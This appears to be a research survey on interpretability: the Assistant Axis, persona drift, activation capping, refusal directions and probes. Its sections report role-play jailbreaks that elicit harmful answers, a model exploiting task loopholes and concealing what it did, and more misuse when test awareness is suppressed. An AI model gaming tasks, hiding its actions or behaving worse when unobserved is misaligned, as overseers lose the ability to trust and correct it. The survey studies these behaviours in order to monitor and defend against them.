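A reply's projection onto the Assistant Axis depended mostly on the latest user message, rather than on a gradual build-up over the conversation. Lu and colleagues turned about 15,000 user messages into vectors and used them to predict the projection of the next reply. The messages explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the projection, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how much it had changed since the previous reply. Practical questions, technical explanations and editing kept the projection high. Emotional disclosures, questions about the model's inner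 experience and requests for a particular literary voice lowered it. The model can still contribute to its own drift, because the user's next message responds to what the model has just written.

A conversation can also bring the projection back up. In one example, Qwen played someone who sells inside information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its projection returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half the attempts.

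Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, looked for drift in 57 real coding sessions, some with thousands of steps. They copied each session at various points and asked the copy a personal question, such as which programming language it liked best. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to an assistant's manner. They tested one session with 23 models, and 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower than they did after meaningless text of the same length. Across the 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first point tested and declined slightly afterwards.

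This could be reconciled with the stable coding conversations that Lu and colleagues saw, because they measured activations during replies about code, whereas Ding and colleagues judged answers to personal questions asked after the coding. A model could stay close to the assistant while replying about code and still express a preference when asked personal questions afterwards. The size of the shift across all the sessions depended heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average score rose under some of the five judge models and fell under others.

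### What the distance says about harm

To test whether a low projection precedes harmful behaviour, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, which gave 2,750 opening turns. They followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions, asked separately as a second turn, and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer. Lower projections in the first turn went with more harmful answers in the second, with correlations between −0.39 and −0.52.

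Squaring these figures shows that the projection accounts for about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in harm between openings. The projection would predict the harm of an individual reply less well, because averaging over 440 questions removes much of the variation between questions. The role instruction also stays in the conversation during the second turn, so an instruction to play a criminal might lower the projection and separately lead to harmful answers.

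The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant along the axis, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. The axis misses this difference partly because it is built from an average over 275 roles. Averaging keeps what the roles have in common, mainly that they are not the assistant, and largely cancels out the differences between kind and cruel characters.

Suppose a second direction, at right angles to the Assistant Axis, separates kind characters from cruel ones. If the angel is at (−10, 8) and the demon is at (−10, −8), both have a projection of −10 onto the axis, so no threshold on that projection can separate them.

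A high projection is more informative than a low one. Activations near the assistant end very rarely preceded harmful answers. Among characters far from that end, only some complied with harmful requests at substantial rates, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. An alarm for low projections would therefore catch many harmful role-plays, but it would also flag harmless characters, poetry and conversations in which people in distress are getting good support. If harmful conversations are rare, most alarms would be false. Low projections are better used to select conversations for a second check of their content.

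A high projection is reassuring only in cases like those Lu and colleagues tested, where the model gave harmful answers by taking on a role. A model can also give a harmful answer in the calm, helpful style of an assistant.

### Steering along the axis

Lu and colleagues also steered models along the axis to test whether it affects behaviour. They used 50 roles that the models usually played while still describing themselves as AI. Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on the role completely. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma often switched to mystical, poetic prose whatever the role.

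Another test paired harmful questions with instructions to play a character willing to answer them, in 1,100 combinations. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of these combinations, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the questions alone. Steering towards the assistant reduced the rate substantially. The steered models mostly still discussed the topic but gave a harmless answer, and refusals increased only slightly in some models. Steering along the axis therefore has a different effect from steering along a refusal direction, although both can reduce harm.

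Ding and colleagues found a case where restoring the projection did not restore the behaviour. In Qwen 3 32B, they measured how much a coding session had lowered the projection, then added the missing amount back along the published axis at layer 32. As they increased the dose, the projection recovered, but the judged score fell by 0.24 points. The rank correlation between projection and score was −0.80. With only four doses, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance a third of the time. They did not check whether steering made the text less fluent. The result shows that a normal projection does not guarantee normal answers, but it does not show that the axis has no effect on persona.

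### Activation capping

Constant steering also changes replies that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which sets a minimum projection τ and raises activations that fall below it. With v as the axis scaled to length one, the rule for an activation h is

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Despite its name, the cap is a lower limit on the projection. If τ is 10 and the projection is 4, the minimum is −6, so the rule adds 6v and raises the projection to 10. If the projection is 15, the minimum is 0 and the rule changes nothing.

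Of the thresholds and groups of layers tested in Qwen and Llama, the best results came from capping projections onto the Assistant Axis in layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. The threshold was the 25th percentile of projections across the collected responses, which is roughly where the average assistant response lies. Capping must therefore alter many ordinary replies, though probably most only slightly.

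The best settings reduced the rate of harmful answers to the role-based requests by nearly 60 per cent, according to the paper, or by roughly half, according to Anthropic's summary. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and some settings improved them slightly. If 65 to 89 per cent of answers are harmful to begin with, a 60 per cent reduction still leaves about 26 to 35 per cent harmful.

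The reduction may be somewhat smaller on new data, because Lu and colleagues used the same jailbreak and capability scores to choose the settings and to report the results. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing the settings before testing them on separate data. Lu and colleagues also tried the chosen settings on several long conversations. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions about awakening an AI, and in another, Llama had endorsed suicidal thoughts. With capping, Qwen hedged and Llama recognised the signs of distress. The user's messages were replayed from the original conversations, so the user could not react to the new replies.

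Lu and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The users in their conversations were simulated, and judge models scored behaviour that is hard to define. None of the three models was a frontier model or trained to reason at length, and Qwen ran with its thinking mode off. The assistant persona may not correspond to a single direction, and some of it may be in the weights without showing up in the activations.

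### The axis in other languages

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B with 30 of the roles and 50 questions. Its English version had a cosine of 0.964 with the published axis, close to the 0.969 between two of its own runs. The English axis is therefore easy to reproduce, at least in this model.

They repeated the procedure in 30 other languages. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili and tended to be higher for languages with more text on the web (rank correlation 0.774). Measurement noise explains little of the gap. The axes from two separate Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886, and correcting for noise in both languages would raise the cosine between Swahili and English only to about 0.41. Mistranslations may explain part of the rest, because a language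 model translated all the prompts and no native speakers checked them.

The thresholds for capping did not carry over from English to other languages. The average default activation was above the threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages, so capping would alter ordinary replies in those languages. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model starts out closer to role-play in languages with less text on the web. The low projections alone don't establish this, because average activations may differ between languages whatever character the model is playing. To flag unusually low projections fairly, a monitor would need a baseline for each language.

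Across nine languages, strong steering towards the assistant reduced the rate of harmful help with role-based requests from 51.1 to 22.9 per cent. At that strength, each language's own axis and the English axis reduced the rate by similar amounts.

Yoo and colleagues also examined which words each axis promotes by estimating how a direction in the middle of the network affects the final output. In most languages, the assistant end promoted words such as "recommendations" and "policies", while the other end promoted Chinese literary terms. This is consistent with the evidence from Gemma's base version that the axis partly measures writing style.

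### Emotion and test-awareness directions

Anthropic has taken similar readings from its own models. It used stories about 171 emotions to compute a direction for each one in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later applied the method to Claude Mythos Preview. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses the results from the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model. On tasks the models preferred, the readings correlated at 0.35 to 0.43 with arousal (how intense an emotion is), but only −0.14 to 0.22 with valence (how pleasant it is). Anthropic concluded that the readings reflected engagement more than positive feeling.

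As with the angel and demon, we cannot tell from a direction's label how its readings relate to harm. The desperation reading rose before Mythos Preview exploited loopholes in tasks it could not solve, and fell once it found a workaround. In other tests, steering towards pleasant emotions increased destructive actions, and steering towards unpleasant ones reduced them. Monitoring for negative emotions would be the wrong way to detect destructive actions in those tests.

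Peiris argues that the emotion directions may track situations, such as having few options left, which people happen to describe in emotional terms. Emotion readings would then miss any part of the situation at right angles to all 171 directions. Peiris proposes testing this by taking emotion readings in episodes where Mythos Preview concealed what it had done, which the system card analyses only with other methods. Flat readings in those episodes would support the view that emotion directions miss something important.

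The available result on test awareness comes from an intervention described in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic says that suppressing the model's representations of being tested modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The model might therefore behave worse in real use than in tests. Anthropic also offers another explanation, that the model recognises misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do so in real use too.

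## What the cosine between two directions says about their effects

Researchers can compare directions for refusal, harmfulness, persona and emotion by cosine, but the cosine alone doesn't show whether two directions represent the same concept or whether adding them to activations has the same effect. These are separate questions, as is whether either direction is stable enough to compare. Vectors with cosines as low as 0.07 have steered a model about equally well, while vectors with moderate cosines have had almost no effect. Researchers still often take a low cosine as evidence that a model represents two concepts separately, and a high one as evidence that two directions have the same effect.

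### How stable a direction is

A difference-in-means direction comes from a limited sample, and another sample would give a slightly different direction. To find out how different, a researcher can split the data in half, compute the direction from each half and take the cosine between the two results. This split-half cosine limits how high the cosine with any other direction can be. If each computed direction is the true one plus an unrelated error, then

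measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁ r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the split-half cosines of the two directions. If both are 0.65, even two directions that are truly identical will have a measured cosine of only about 0.65. The noise correction for the Swahili version of the Assistant Axis uses the same formula.

Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, computed split-half cosines for emotion directions in Moshi, an open speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. Each direction was the difference in means between recordings of one emotion and neutral recordings, with 800 recordings per emotion from ten speakers. Each half contained five of the speakers, so no voice appeared in both.

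At layer 24, the "angry" directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, and "angry" had a cosine of 0.60 with "surprise". For "happy", the corresponding cosines were 0.60 and 0.59. If the "surprise" directions from the two halves match about as closely as the "angry" ones, the corrected cosine between "angry" and "surprise" is 0.60/0.65, or 0.92, so the raw value understates their similarity. "Angry", "happy" and "surprise" are hard to distinguish across speakers. "Sad" is easier to distinguish, since the cosine between its two halves was 0.58 higher than its cosine with its nearest neighbour.

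The cosines between the directions for different emotions were higher when Kuli computed both from all ten speakers. About a third of that apparent similarity came from the shared voices.

Subtracting the same baseline from two averages can also raise the cosine between the resulting directions. If the averages for angry, happy and neutral speech are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The directions from neutral to angry and from neutral to happy then meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5, even though angry and happy speech are no more similar to each other than either is to neutral speech.

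A split-half cosine reflects only the kinds of variation that differ between the halves. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* repeatedly computed refusal directions for one category of request from samples of 32 refused and 32 answered prompts. The average cosine between directions for the same category was between 0.96 and 0.99. Some of these samples overlapped, since any two samples of 32 from a pool of 50 hate-speech prompts share at least 14. More importantly, the prompts in each category came from a single dataset. The average cosine between refusal directions from a large training pool and one from XSTest was 0.70. A cosine of 0.6 between refusal directions from two different datasets is therefore not much lower than one would expect when both directions come from the same contrast.

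A low cosine is stronger evidence that two directions differ when both are stable. The same study computed one direction by contrasting refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, and another by contrasting refused harmless prompts with answered harmless ones. Their split-half cosines were 0.92 and 0.77, but the cosine between them was only about 0.10, or 0.12 after correction. Both contrasts compare refused with answered prompts, but only the first also compares harmful with harmless ones, so the result fits the evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. However, versions of the second direction from two datasets had a cosine of just 0.15, which makes this interpretation less certain. That direction may reflect the particular prompts more than a general way of refusing harmless requests.

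### Agreement between individual examples

A direction can be stable even if it describes individual examples poorly. Many steering vectors are averages of differences dᵢ, each of which compares two activations for the same question. The directional agreement of n such differences is their average cosine with their mean s:

agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(dᵢ, s)

If every difference has length one, the agreement equals the length of the mean. If the agreement is 0.3, a typical difference has a component of 0.3 along the mean and about 0.95 at right angles to it, so it mostly points elsewhere. Averaging 500 differences shrinks the unrelated parts by a factor of about 22. Means from two separate sets of 500 would therefore have a cosine of about 0.98, and the split-half test would not detect how weakly the individual differences agree.

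*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether directional agreement predicts how well steering works. The researchers used the chat version of Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, such as its willingness to have its goals changed. For each question, they took the difference between the layer 13 activation with the answer that shows the behaviour and the activation with the answer that doesn't. They averaged these differences over 250 questions, added the average to the model's activations on 500 new questions and measured how the gap between the two answers' logits changed.

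Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired, meaning that it made the intended answer less likely relative to the other. The model's choice may have stayed the same on those questions. With all seven wordings of the training prompts, steering moved the average in the intended direction, but it backfired on 29 to 43 per cent of individual questions, depending on the wording. In single datasets, the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent.

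The separation between the two sets of training activations also predicted success. Braun and colleagues projected both sets onto the steering direction and computed

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the average projections for the two kinds of answer and σ₊ and σ₋ their standard deviations. If the projections follow normal distributions with equal spread, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 and a d′ of 3 to one of 0.98. Separation and agreement were correlated, so they do not count as two independent pieces of evidence. A researcher can compute either one before steering anything, which makes them useful as warnings.

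The cosine between steering vectors was a much poorer guide to their effects. Vectors trained on the same questions but with different prompt wordings had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no wording worked clearly better than the others. Repeated samples of 200 to 500 examples with the same wording gave cosines above 0.99, so sampling error does not explain the low values. A more likely reason is that activations were recorded just before the answer for some wordings and at the answer itself for others, where the model is already predicting the next token. The vectors would then differ in ways that have little to do with the behaviour.

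*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, reaches the same conclusions about agreement and separation, but it uses the same model and datasets, so it is not an independent replication. The thesis attributes unreliable steering to a mismatch between a single vector and behaviours that the model may represent non-linearly. Low agreement fits this explanation, but Braun and colleagues also mention a simpler one, that the training examples may fail to isolate the behaviour. Telling the two apart would require better examples of the same behaviour. Testing free-form replies would also help, since all these results come from choosing between two answers.

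### Different refusal directions with similar effects

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers 11 categories of refusal, including crime, hate speech, professional advice, requests too incomplete to answer, and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and content rules and one for missing information and things the model can't do.

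Cosines within a category are 0.96 or more, so these differences are too large to be sampling error. The similarity between categories is harder to judge, because ten of the 11 directions are computed by subtracting the average of harmless prompts drawn from the same pool. By the triangle argument, a cosine of 0.5 means only that two categories' averages are about as far from each other as from the harmless average.

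Although the directions differ, adding any of them made Gemma refuse nearly every prompt. The test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the model refused half of each without steering. Depending on the direction, adding a vector of length 100 made it refuse 92 to 100 per cent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 per cent of the harmless ones. The study concludes that the directions act as a single control for how often the model refuses.

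That conclusion is too strong, because differences between directions can't show up when the model refuses almost everything. Adding a vector of length 100 along one direction also moves the activation by 50 along any direction whose cosine with the first is 0.5. If the added vectors are long enough, even moderately related directions should therefore have similar effects.

The directions' effects differed more when steering was weaker. At length 30, Gemma refused from 38 per cent of harmless prompts, with the direction for incomplete requests, to 82 per cent, with the direction for professional advice. The absolute figures are doubtful, because at length 10 the model reportedly refused only 20 to 29 per cent of harmless prompts, less than the half it was supposed to refuse without steering. The comparison between directions at the same strength is more trustworthy.

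Another exception occurred at full strength in Qwen-7B-Chat, where the direction for incomplete requests left the model refusing about half of the prompts in each set. Each of the other ten directions raised refusals of harmful prompts to at least 93 per cent. The effects of the opposite interventions varied more between categories, which is further evidence that the directions are not interchangeable.

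The directions also changed the reasons that models gave for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old woman, a model steered along the direction for humanising questions replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand. A judge model sorted 25 steered replies per direction by the reason given. In Gemma, all the refusals with the humanising direction cited the model's own limits, while most of those with the safety directions cited harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3 8B, where safety was the most common reason even with the humanising direction, at 48 per cent. Comparing only refusal rates would therefore miss some differences between the directions' effects.

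To explain the similar refusal rates, the study used sparse autoencoders to break Gemma's activations into 16,384 features. For each category, it listed 1,000 features that fired more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At each of three layers, 878 to 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. This suggests that the categories share a large core of features, but the lists may also overlap because they are long enough to include many features that rarely fire on either set of prompts.

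### Cones of refusal directions

Directions with a shared effect can fill a whole region of activation space. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, describe such regions as cones. A cone of n dimensions contains every direction of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular directions of length one, and the coefficients λ are zero or positive but not all zero. With two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between b₁ and b₂. Negative coefficients are excluded because reversing a refusal direction should reverse its effect. Wollschläger and colleagues report refusal cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Within the Qwen family, larger models seemed to allow more dimensions, perhaps because their residual streams are wider (5,120 coordinates in the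 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one).

Two directions in the same cone can have any cosine from 0 to 1. In a five-dimensional cone, the direction through the middle has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with each edge. Two directions drawn uniformly at random from that cone have an average cosine of 0.70. If two studies of the same model report refusal directions with a cosine of 0.3, both directions may lie in one cone, whereas a negative cosine would rule this out.

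The cones do not establish that a model has five separate ways of deciding to refuse. Wollschläger and colleagues judged all the directions against the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding distinct mechanisms. A model may also never use some of these directions on ordinary prompts, even if changing its activations along them would change its output.

### Perpendicular directions that interact

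Two directions with a cosine of zero do not necessarily have independent effects. Removing the component along one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at that layer, but later blocks take the altered activation as input. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues found that intervening on either of two perpendicular refusal directions changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

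They therefore propose a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one throughout a set of layers does not change the cosine between the activations and the other direction at any layer in the set. A redefined inner product, such as the causal inner product, would not replace this test because it does not account for how later blocks respond.

The test has a small flaw, because removing a component shortens the activation, which increases the size of its cosine with every direction perpendicular to the removed one. If the activation's cosine with the removed direction is 0.12, the increase is only 0.7 per cent. More seriously, Wollschläger and colleagues measured the cosines at the last token of harmful prompts, and the directions might interact at other tokens or on other text.

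They found several refusal directions that barely affected one another by this measure. So independent directions can have the same effect on the output, and perpendicular directions can still interact in the layers before it.

### Refusal directions after different kinds of training

Cosines can also compare versions of the same model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests: supervised fine-tuning on example replies, the same fine-tuning with written reasoning added before each reply, and ORPO, a form of preference training that uses pairs of better and worse replies.

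The researchers computed a refusal direction for each trained model from 256 pairs of prompts. Norms grow with depth, so they divided each difference in means r by the average activation norm μ at its layer:

relative length = ‖r‖ / μ

This avoids the bias towards late layers that comes from looking for the longest raw difference, and it has no effect on cosines.

All three kinds of training turned the refusal direction away from the base model's, each in a different way. In each model, the directions from supervised and preference training were closer to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Gemma, the cosine between the supervised and preference directions fell only from 0.80 to 0.72 over the late layers. In Llama and Qwen, the direction's relative length peaked between about layers 22 and 30 after supervised or preference training and then declined, but after training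 with reasoning it rose gradually without a sharp peak.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning examples create a different kind of refusal computation. The cosines alone are weak evidence for this, because separate training runs can shift a model's representations in ways unrelated to refusal. Repeating the same training method with another random seed, or measuring the cosines for an unrelated concept, would provide a baseline. A simpler explanation for the gradual rise in relative length could be that a model that learned to reason before answering has not settled on a refusal by the end of the prompt, whereas the other models have.

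The cosines did not match how similarly the models behaved. The table shows the percentage of disguised harmful requests each model answered unsafely and the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding requests it refused.

| Model and measure | Supervised | Supervised with reasoning | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unsafe answers | 47.8 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| Llama, harmless refused | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
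| Gemma, unsafe answers | 44.2 | 38.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma, harmless refused | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen, unsafe answers | 35.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen, harmless refused | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

In all three models, the two supervised methods gave the most similar rates of unsafe answers, although their refusal directions were not the most similar. On harmless requests, supervised and preference training were the closest pair only in Gemma. Some of the differences in behaviour may come from the data, since preference training needed paired replies and used different prompts.

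The relative length was more useful for choosing where to steer. Nguyen and colleagues steered Gemma and Qwen towards refusal at one of two sets of layers: the five with the greatest relative length, or the five where swapping activations between prompts had changed refusal most. In Gemma trained with reasoning, steering at the first set cut unsafe answers by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 at the second. In Qwen after supervised training, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points. In Gemma, the first set comes earlier than the second, so part of its advantage may be that more blocks remained to respond to the change.

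### When a cosine forecasts transfer

Two steering vectors with a high cosine might each work where the other does. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) examined this for written reasoning in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. Models often choose the suggested answer without mentioning the cue. To make them mention it more often, the researchers used a steering vector computed from reasoning that mentioned the cue and reasoning that didn't.

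Vectors with high cosines sometimes have similar effects. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for three of the four kinds of cue had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, while cosines between random directions were within about 0.02 of zero. Vectors computed for one cue worked about as well on other cues as those cues' own vectors did. A vector built from template sentences had a cosine of 0.80 with one built from the model's own reasoning, and the two had similar effects.

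Two other results do not fit this pattern. The vector computed on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, worked on other datasets even though it did not align with their vectors. It came from an early layer, so the low cosine may partly reflect how the residual stream changes with depth. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets aligned moderately, but steering with them had little or no effect overall. These vectors may share a direction that separates the two kinds of reasoning but does not influence what the model writes.

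The setting in which Nguyen and colleagues applied a vector mattered more than where the vector came from. With the professor cue, steering Gemma-3 12B increased the share of reasoning that mentioned the cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 (about nine questions out of 150) on a set of graduate-level science questions. The cosine between two vectors contains no information about the setting, so it could not have predicted these differences.

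The emotion directions in Moshi are a clearer, though incomplete, success for cosine. Kuli added each direction at three layers while the model spoke 720 neutral sentences, and an emotion classifier scored the recordings. Random vectors of the same length hardly changed the scores. The table shows the average score for the requested emotion, the strongest competing emotion, and the score of real speech expressing the requested emotion.

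| Direction added | Score for requested emotion | Strongest competitor | Real speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.18 | Happy, 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Happy | 0.48 | Surprise, 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Sad | 0.65 | Happy, 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Surprise | 0.14 | Happy, 0.46 | 0.46 |

Steering along any of the three directions that were hard to tell apart made the speech sound happy to the classifier, while the more distinct "sad" direction made it sound sad. Kuli concludes that comparing split-half cosines shows in advance which emotions will steer correctly. This holds for three of the four emotions. The exception is "happy", whose split-half cosine was only 0.01 higher than its cosine with "surprise", yet steering along it produced mostly happy speech. The cosines correctly indicated that the three directions would have similar effects, but not which emotion they would produce. This is a small test, because only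 one emotion had a distinct direction and no human listeners judged the speech.

Part of the failure with anger comes from Moshi's speech output rather than from the directions. When Moshi re-rendered real angry recordings without steering, they kept only 40 per cent of their anger score. Steered speech scored 25 per cent as high as real angry speech, but 56 per cent as high as the re-rendered recordings.

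Moshi's activations contain information that distinguishes the three emotions, even though the emotions' directions are similar. A linear probe at layer 24 classified angry, happy and surprised recordings from speakers it had not trained on with 68 per cent accuracy, against 33 per cent for guessing. Subtracting neutral speech, however, mostly picks out what the three emotions have in common.

Kuli then tried to separate the directions by removing their shared component. Removing all of it changed the cosine between "angry" and "happy" from 0.69 to −0.56, but "angry" then had almost no effect, with a score of 0.02. Removing half raised the anger score to 0.29, lowered the competing happy score to 0.16, and made the words easier to recognise, but it made steering towards surprise worse. The shared component evidently carries part of what makes speech sound angry, so a lower cosine between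 two directions does not guarantee that their effects will be easier to separate.

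## Testing whether a measure predicts or controls behaviour

Cosines between directions are a poor substitute for testing the directions on behaviour. The weakest such test is a correlation, like the one between projections onto the Assistant Axis and harmful answers. Predictions on new examples and interventions are stronger tests. A stricter prediction test can also require the measure to improve on predictions from the model's text and token probabilities, and a stricter intervention test can require evidence that the model normally relies on the direction.

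### Prediction on new examples

The usual score for prediction is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), familiar from the tests of refusal directions. If s₊ is the score of a random positive example, such as a deceptive reply, and s₋ that of a random negative one, the full definition counts ties as half:

AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

Suppose a probe gives two deceptive replies scores of 5 and 2, and three honest replies scores of 3, 1 and 0. The deceptive reply scores higher in five of the six pairs of one deceptive and one honest reply, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of positives above a threshold against the share of negatives above it, for every possible threshold.

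The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every projection by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. The direction therefore doesn't need to be scaled to length one. Switching from projections to cosines can reorder the examples and change the AUROC.

A probe's AUROC on its training examples means little, because an activation has thousands of coordinates and the probe can fit chance patterns in the sample. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained linear probes to detect answers containing claims that the supplied documents did not support. They took the activations from a separate model as it processed the documents, the question and the finished answer. When that model was Qwen2.5 14B, a probe on all the coordinates had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its 15,090 training answers but 0.801 on 2,700 new ones. Restricting the probe to the 512 directions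 of greatest variance raised the AUROC on the new answers to 0.894.

Choosing the best layer and token position on the test data inflates a measure's AUROC, just as it exaggerates the effect of a refusal direction chosen the same way. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the AUROC of a useless measure has a standard deviation of about 0.058. The best of 160 independent useless measures, one for each combination of 32 layers and five positions, would score about 0.65. Similarity between layers would reduce this inflation.

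A large test set reduces the bias that comes from choosing the best configuration by its test score. Rathmayr and colleagues scored about 944 configurations on their 2,700 test answers. To estimate the bias, they chose the best of 84 versions of their detector on a random half of the answers and scored it on the other half, repeating this 400 times. Choosing the best version overstated the AUROC by only 0.002.

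### Added value over the output

A probe can predict errors well and still add nothing to what a researcher could learn from the reply itself. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured what activations add beyond the reply for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one task, the models recalled the identifiers of cybersecurity techniques and weaknesses, and a reply was wrong if it contained an identifier that does not exist. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

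The baseline combined five kinds of information: the answer, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on each kind and another to combine their scores. They then added a score from a probe at 70 per cent of the network's depth. They kept all replies to the same prompt together, in either the training data or the test data.

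| Model and task | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, activations alone | AUROC, both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Activations alone predicted errors better on recall than on multiple choice, but adding them to the baseline helped less on recall. For Llama on multiple choice, the original baseline included the text of the selected option but not the explanation Llama often wrote with it. Including the full response reduced the gain from activations from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing the generation signals from the baseline raised the gain but made the combined detector worse, so a large gain can simply reflect a weak baseline.

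A gain of 0.004 may still matter, because the recall baseline left little room for improvement. In both models, adding activations corrected a net 14 per cent of the pairs that the baseline had ranked wrongly on recall. On multiple choice, with full responses in the baseline, it corrected 16 to 17 per cent. The recall baseline may also be unusually strong because it could partly memorise which identifiers were false. The same identifiers could appear in training and test replies, and for Qwen the identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. The result for identifiers not seen in training is unknown.

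### Topic, length and format

A probe can predict a behaviour on new data by detecting something that merely correlates with it. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664 on Rathmayr and colleagues' test answers, perhaps because longer answers have more room for an unsupported claim. Comparing only answers of similar length lowered their probe's AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explained little of its success.

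Which model wrote the answers mattered more. The answers came from six models, and the share with unsupported claims ranged from 9.3 per cent for GPT-4 to 55.8 per cent for Mistral 7B. When the answers are pooled, a probe can therefore raise its score by recognising which model wrote each one. Within single models, the average AUROC was 0.857.

The question alone can also help predict whether a model will answer correctly. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) studied probes that predict, before Llama 3 8B answers a factual question, whether it will be right. For comparison, they trained a predictor that had no access to Llama and used only embeddings of the questions. These came from a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, too small to store many facts. The predictor's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to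 0.83 on six datasets.

The question's subject and format are easily identified shortcuts, because Llama may know more about some subjects than others and can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question half the time. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the question-only predictor scored 0.83 and a probe on Llama's activations scored 0.89. When the training and test questions came from different subjects, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.70.

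Seo and colleagues subtract the question-only score from the probe's to estimate how much the model is aware of its own knowledge. On ParaRel, the difference rose from 0.06 to 0.13 when they separated the subjects. This doesn't necessarily mean that the probe used more information about Llama, because in both cases it corrected about a third of the pairs that the question-only predictor had ranked wrongly. With separate subjects, an output measure also did slightly better than the probe. It used Llama's first-token probabilities when asked for a one-word answer, and had an AUROC of 0.73.

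The format of a prompt can be an even stronger cue. Researchers had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages and interpreted the probes' success as a sign that models recognise when they are being tested. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, using two sets of prompts matched for length, then rewrote chat messages as multiple-choice questions and structured word problems. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

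| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Chat messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chat messages in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

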